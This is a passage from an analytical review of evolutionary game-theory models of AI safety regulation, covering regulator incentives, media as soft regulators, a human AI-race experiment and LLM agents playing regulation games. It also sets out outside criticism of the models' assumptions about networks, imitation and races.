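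In the model, average compliance over a full cycle with all users adopting is 1 − c_R/(b_fo − v), which is two thirds in this example. The average share of regulators who enforce is c_P/u, or one third. Doubling the fine would halve enforcement and leave average compliance unchanged, because fewer regulators would be enough to deter developers from breaking the rules. Doubling the net bounty would raise compliance to five sixths. A government that wants more compliance should therefore strengthen regulators' incentives before it raises fines on developers.

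### Users who check the regulator's record

The other remedy is conditional trust, where users can see each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator has a good one. A regulator that slacks now loses its users, and its funding with them. Its gain from enforcing is

−c_R + b_R·x + (b_fo − v)·x(1 − y).

When all users trust conditionally and all developers comply, enforcing is worth b_R − c_R to the regulator, or 3.5 with b_R = 4 and c_R = 0.5. The regulator therefore gains from enforcing even when there are no violators to catch, which the bounty could not achieve. Alalawi and colleagues find that conditional trust then leads to adoption, compliance and enforcement at every bounty size they tried, whether or not unsafe AI harms users.

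If enforcement costs 5 instead, the gain at full compliance is −1, and regulators slack again. A bounty can still make enforcement worthwhile while there are offenders, but it only brings back the cycles. Conditional trust can also leave users worse off when enforcement is expensive. If unsafe AI is better for users than no AI, conditional users miss out because no regulator has earned their trust, while unconditional users adopt it anyway.

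The policy advice follows from b_R and c_R. Enforcement could be costly because evaluators compete with AI companies for computing power and experts. To lower this cost, Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess large AI systems, citing Britain's investment in its AI Safety Institute, and subsidise promising evaluators. To make track records public, they suggest a register that links each AI model to its evaluations. They also suggest that evaluators announce their planned tests in advance and later explain how they dealt with unexpected findings.

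The advice to publish regulators' track records depends on how regulators are funded. In this model, a regulator has reason to protect its reputation because it loses its income, b_R, when users stay away. A public agency with a fixed budget would lose nothing, so publishing its record would not be enough unless a government tied its funding or its staff's careers to that record. Users also need more than one regulator to compare, or at least the option of doing without AI. The model assumes that they get accurate information about regulators for free.

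Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their regulator model does not fully capture the race between developers. In the model, a developer that breaks the rules saves c_P but does not overtake anyone. In a short race, where overtaking a safe rival wins the whole prize, a fine that works in the regulator model could be far too small to deter rule-breaking.

### Journalists in place of regulators

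Conditional trust requires someone to supply the information. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, ask whether journalists could do this without a regulator. Cimpeanu is the fourth of the paper's eighteen authors. One of the paper's examples is a Vox investigation into contracts that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the story came out.

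In the model, users can adopt every AI product, adopt none, or follow one of two media outlets. The good outlet investigates developers and identifies a safe or unsafe one correctly with probability q, but following it costs the user c_i. The bad outlet is free and no better than a coin toss. A safe product gives the user b_u and an unsafe one costs c_u. With b_u = 0.4, c_u = 0.8, q = 0.9 and c_i = 0.1, the user's payoffs are:

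| User's policy | Developer is safe | Developer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everything | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| Adopt nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the bad outlet | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Follow the good outlet | 0.26 | −0.18 |

A developer earns b_c when a user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs c_c. If every user follows the good outlet, a safe developer makes a sale with probability q = 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q = 0.1. Safe development is then more profitable if c_c is below (2q − 1)·b_c, which is 0.32 when b_c = 0.4. In the simulations the threshold is lower, at about 0.25, as one would expect when some users do not follow the good outlet.

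Correia da Fonseca and colleagues report a limit of about 0.35 on the cost of following the good outlet. The payoffs above suggest that this is too high. Good reporting is most valuable to a user when two thirds of developers are safe, because adopting everything and adopting nothing are then equally good, but even then it is worth only about 0.21.

Good reporting can also lead users to stop following it. Once most developers are safe, users gain little from following the news, so they stop and adopt everything. Unsafe developers then exploit them until good reporting becomes worth following again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes of strategies, and 38.6% of them instead ended with no adoption and no safe development. In one example, starting with 50% of developers safe led to lasting cycles, and starting with 45% led to collapse. Simulations in which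 agents occasionally tried a random strategy did escape the collapsed state.

Cooperation averaged 54% across all the starting mixes. This figure somewhat overstates how well the media worked, because it counts a user who adopts an unsafe product as cooperating.

Balabanova and colleagues put regulators back in and make commentators a fourth population with interests of their own. Cimpeanu is listed fifth, again in alphabetical order, and the paper by Balabanova and colleagues appeared online in a Royal Society journal in April 2026. A commentator who investigates pays c_I and always gets the story right. One who does not investigate is wrong with probability p_w. Being right earns a reputational benefit b_I and being wrong costs c_w. If x is now the share of users who follow commentators, investigating pays when

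x·p_w·(b_I + c_w) > c_I.

With p_w = 0.5, c_w = 1 and all users following, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile whenever b_I is positive. If it costs 5, b_I has to exceed 9, which is more than twice the 4 that a user gains from a safe product.

If commentators such as journalists investigate developers, safe development and adoption are stable as long as investigating is worthwhile and developers earn more from a sale than they spend on compliance (b_P > c_P). Regulators don't enforce the rules in this outcome, but enforcement isn't needed. If commentators investigate regulators instead, stable safe development with enforcement requires worthwhile investigations, funding that exceeds the cost of enforcement (b_R > c_R), and a fine that exceeds the cost of compliance (u > c_P). This is again conditional trust, based on reputations that the commentators report.

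Reporting on developers therefore still works when enforcement is too expensive for regulators. With b_R = 4 and c_R = 5, for example, journalists could not get regulators to enforce by investigating them, but could still make safety profitable by investigating developers. This comparison assumes that both kinds of investigation cost the same and never fail. Finding out whether an AI system is safe is probably much harder for a journalist than finding out whether a regulator carried out its tests. Balabanova and colleagues recommend more transparency from both developers and regulators, which would make either kind of investigation cheaper.

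## How the models fare against experiments and outside criticism

Han's group has tested parts of its theory, first on language models and then, more directly, on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online to play the race game for money. Both have written papers with Cimpeanu, who took no part in this one.

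### People in the race game

Each participant played a company racing against one other person. SAFE moved the company one step and UNSAFE one and a half steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points per round, and UNSAFE always paid more. A player who won or tied could lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of rounds played UNSAFE, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

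Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the predictions that people would play UNSAFE less at 90% than at 60%, and that their taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would affect how they played. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, the 338 participants in the main analysis chose UNSAFE 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%.

This result fits poorly with a model that has only two strategies, always SAFE and always UNSAFE. With the experiment's payoffs and a race of nine rounds (the expected length), developers would earn more if all were safe once the risk passes 13%, and safety would spread on its own once it passes 66%. Unsafe play should therefore dominate at a risk of 60% and nearly vanish at 90%.

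The payoffs suggest why it did not. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each. If one of them plays UNSAFE once in nine rounds, that player wins the whole prize unless a disaster occurs, and the risk of that is only 10%, even when the maximum risk is 90%. That player therefore expects about 99 points. A model in which developers are either always careful or never careful leaves out this temptation.

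Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% condition after seeing that people did not play as predicted. Unsafe play was higher there, at 64%, but 69% of the participants in that condition came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% condition and 43% in the 90% condition. Once the regressions adjust for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the differences between conditions are no longer statistically significant.

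The more interesting findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. In one regression, the odds that a participant played UNSAFE were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. In another, which allows for some pairs playing UNSAFE more often than others overall, the figure drops to 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction to the rival may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

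The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. Participants who were behind played UNSAFE more often if both players had just played SAFE, but this result is significant only when the regression includes the participant's first move. After playing UNSAFE themselves, however, participants were estimated to be more likely to play it again if they were ahead.

### What this means for the network model

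Fernández Domingos and Han list Cimpeanu's network paper among the race models that often leave out conditional unsafe behaviour. The paper's agents never react to a rival during a race. If real developers do, a safety zealot could influence them faster than in Cimpeanu's simulations. A rival that started UNSAFE and then copied the zealot's last move would switch to SAFE in the second round. In the experiment's game, though, that rival would still finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize.

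Behaviour in the experiment also appears noisier than in the network paper's model. To match the results, Fernández Domingos and Han set β, the weight that agents give to earnings, to 0.01. An agent then copies someone who is 50 points ahead only 62% of the time. At Cimpeanu's value of 1, it would almost always do so. The estimate is based on only three medians, one for each level of risk, so its exact value is unreliable.

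The experiment had no regulator or network, and participants couldn't copy anyone outside their own pair, so it didn't test whether hubs spread safety or whether sanctions work. The prize came to about 11 points per round in a market worth 4, which makes this a fairly short race and leaves the claim about over-regulation in long races untested. Every participant also had a rival, so there was no comparison to show whether competition itself causes unsafe play. The prize was also small, at £2, and a company that could lose its entire business might pay more attention to the difference between 60% and 90%.

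### Language models in the regulation and media games

In its other tests, the group replaced the agents with language models. For *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave the payoffs of the regulation game to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral AI's Mistral Large. In each game, three copies of the same model played a user, a developer and a regulator. Cimpeanu is one of the paper's eighteen authors.

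The table shows the usual outcome when they played a single round. "Cooperation" means that users adopt AI, developers comply and regulators enforce.

| Users' trust | Cost of enforcing | Evolutionary theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 0.5 | Adoption without compliance or enforcement | Mostly no adoption | Much like GPT-4o |
| Unconditional | 5 | Adoption without compliance or enforcement | Mostly no adoption | Cooperation |
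| Conditional | 0.5 | Cooperation | Cooperation | No adoption, compliance or enforcement |
| Conditional | 5 | Cooperation breaks down | Mostly cooperation | No adoption, compliance or enforcement |

The third row matters most because it tests conditional trust with cheap enforcement, the group's main remedy. GPT-4o behaved as the theory predicts, but Mistral Large did the opposite. When Buscemi and colleagues gave one of the agents a personality, such as a strict regulator or a cautious user, cooperation mostly collapsed with GPT-4o too. Over ten rounds without conditional trust, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral's cooperation dipped and then recovered.

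Balabanova and colleagues ran the same two models in their media game, and the results matched the theory more closely. Commentators investigated when the reputational reward was large enough. When they investigated developers, the developers mostly played safe and regulators did not enforce, as the theory predicts. But when they investigated regulators, developers were less safe than predicted, and regulators still mostly did not enforce.

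The wording of the prompt may have affected these choices. Balabanova and colleagues labelled the actions "Option A" and "Option B" so that words like "trust" would not sway the models. But their sample prompt describes the lax regulator before the strict one and the fast developer before the cautious one, while its list of payoffs makes Option A the strict or cautious choice. A model that matched the labels to the order of the descriptions would have mistaken Option A for the lax or fast choice.

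Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the language models may mix the payoffs with what they learned in training about real regulators and companies, but they did not test this. The results are weak evidence about how people or companies behave, since using a different language model could reverse them. They are a better argument against letting language models draft AI rules, which Buscemi and colleagues also warn against.

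### People on networks

The outside criticism below is of methods and assumptions that Cimpeanu's models share with many others, not of Cimpeanu's papers themselves. Some of it is older than the network paper.

The strongest evidence against the network results comes from a large experiment on cooperation. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, had people play with their neighbours on a lattice and on a network with unequal numbers of links. According to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), which fits a model to large experiments of this design, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on the unequal network as well as the lattice.

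Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that people were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had just done so, and concluded that participants ignored their neighbours' earnings. A companion paper, *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), shows that the network does not affect the level of cooperation in a population that includes people who play this way. Cimpeanu's hubs influence others only because agents compare earnings, so they would have no special power to spread safety if agents made no such comparison. The benefit of hubs already shrinks a great deal when agents compare earnings per link instead of totals.

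Companies may differ from laboratory volunteers. They study competitors' profits, and investors move money towards whoever earns more, so unprofitable strategies may disappear even if no manager copies anyone. The experiments were also much shorter than Cimpeanu's simulations, at 50 to 70 rounds compared with 10,000 generations, although AI developers won't have 10,000 generations either.

*How costly punishment, diversity, and density of connectivity influence cooperation* (2017) responds to Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues with a simulation in which diversity does help cooperation, as long as links are sparse. But its agents copy their neighbours' strategies, so it does not address the finding that people do not behave this way.

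Another doubt is whether scale-free networks are common. In a scale-free network, the share of members with k links is proportional to k raised to a negative power. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2018) tested whether this curve was plausible for each of 927 network data sets from biology, technology, society and other fields, and whether other curves fitted better. Only 4% of the data sets met their strictest standard, and 52% met their loosest direct standard. Social networks were weakly scale-free at best.

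Physicists have disputed this. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argues that standard tests can wrongly reject the pattern, and reports that many real networks pass a test based on how the distribution of links changes with network size. The dispute matters less for AI policy than it seems, because hubs need a very unequal distribution, not an exact mathematical curve. Broido and Clauset also describe their networks as generally heavy-tailed, meaning that a few members have far more links than most. Neither study covers AI developers, which is a bigger gap. If the race is between a handful of companies, asking whether their network is scale-free means little.

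### Imitation or foresight

A theory in which large populations learn by copying would also be a poor fit for a handful of companies with lawyers and strategists who work out how rivals and regulators will respond.

The basic dilemma of the short race would arise even if developers planned ahead instead of imitating others. With a speed advantage of 1.5, and ignoring market income, a developer earns more by skipping safety whatever its rival does, as long as the disaster risk is below 0.67. Planning ahead does help when the risk is between 0.67 and 0.78, because a developer that expects its rival to be safe then earns more by being safe itself. A credible promise of safety might therefore be enough in that range, although unsafe development would still tend to spread in a population of imitators.

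Foresight also produces effects that don't appear in imitation models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The two share the revenue, and the first company chooses how much to spend on safety and performance knowing that the specialist will add more later.

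A simplified example with safety alone shows how a safety rule can make a product less safe. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, which the companies split equally, and each company pays the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist's final product to reach 0.45, the general-purpose developer can add nothing, because the specialist must reach 0.45 anyway. The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.225, while the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

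If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the general-purpose developer and a total of 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each wanted to invest more, provided it could rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues prove that both effects occur in a broad class of such games, and that rules aimed only at the general-purpose developer do not backfire.

This does not contradict the race models, since the two companies are partners, not rivals. But it affects the advice to begin with hubs. Laufer and colleagues give a separate reason to regulate hubs that are general-purpose developers, but if the hubs are companies that adapt other people's models, a weak rule for them alone could reduce safety.

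*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models rival firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and a catastrophe hurts every firm, whoever caused it. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely. Han and colleagues, using a quite different method, also found that more competitors widen the dilemma region.

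Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer the catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Below this number, giving each firm more resources makes catastrophe less likely, because firms spend part of them on safety, but above it, more resources make catastrophe more likely. Restricting access to computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms.

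The models differ most on how much one careful company can achieve. In Cimpeanu's short races, zealots reduced unsafe development but could not eliminate it, even with extra funding. According to the University of Chicago's summary, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. A government project that put safety first could have the same effect. If the reactions to rivals in the 2026 experiment are real, they support this view, though the experiment involved pairs of strangers and no binding commitments.

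### Whether there is a race to win

Some critics object to describing AI development as a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), consider the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race, including the incentive to cut corners. If companies and governments skip precautions because they believe they are in a race, models that present AI as a race could add to the problem.

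Companies have also used the idea of an AI race for their own ends. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology firms promoting a race with China in advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen using it to argue against safety regulation. Han's group concludes the opposite, that regulation is most needed in short races. But its models assume an authority that can bind all the developers, and no such authority has power over both the United States and China.

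An article in Lawfare objects that AI has no finish line like the space race's Moon landing, and that military technologies have historically spread quickly to other countries. This challenges the short-race model's assumption that the winner takes everything. If the loser still gets 40% of the prize when an unsafe developer beats a safe one, then with s = 1.5, safety spreads on its own above a risk of about 0.45 instead of 0.78. Developers still earn more by skipping safety below 0.33, so the dilemma region between these thresholds shrinks by nearly three quarters.

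The group can reply that its long-race regime already covers a distant prize, and that developers who believe in a finish line will act as if there were one. Both are fair points, but neither applies to a prize that is close and shared. The case for regulating short races depends heavily on whether being first in AI brings a lasting advantage, which is an empirical question.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

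The advice also depends on how much faster a developer becomes by skipping safety. The short-race thresholds from the first section are very sensitive to this speed, s:

| Speed without safety (s) | All-safe is better above | Safety spreads alone above | Advice at a risk of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.70 | Regulate |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | Regulate |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | Do not regulate |
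| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | Do not regulate |

At a risk of 0.4, a regulator who thinks safety work slows developers by a third (s = 1.5) would intervene, but one who thinks it halves their speed (s = 2) would conclude that intervention does harm, at least if only developers' earnings count. Nobody has good data on which estimate is more accurate.

The disaster risk is harder still to estimate, because there is no track record of developers losing everything after skipping safety. Popular estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity or does comparable damage, measure a different risk, because they include harm to everyone, not only to the developer. They are also largely personal judgements. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, invites readers to enter their own estimates.

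Balabanova and colleagues concede that clear and abundant data on regulatory mechanisms do not yet exist. They argue that AI is developing too fast to wait for such data, and that models can at least compare policies in the meantime. This is a reasonable defence of modelling, but it doesn't justify relying on a particular threshold.

The group's better answer is advice that needs fewer numbers, such as punishing only broken pledges or distinguishing early races from late ones. But even that distinction requires judging the size of the prize, and the companies' own forecasts are least reliable on that point. Companies have reason to exaggerate the prize when they seek investment and to play it down when they hope to avoid regulation.
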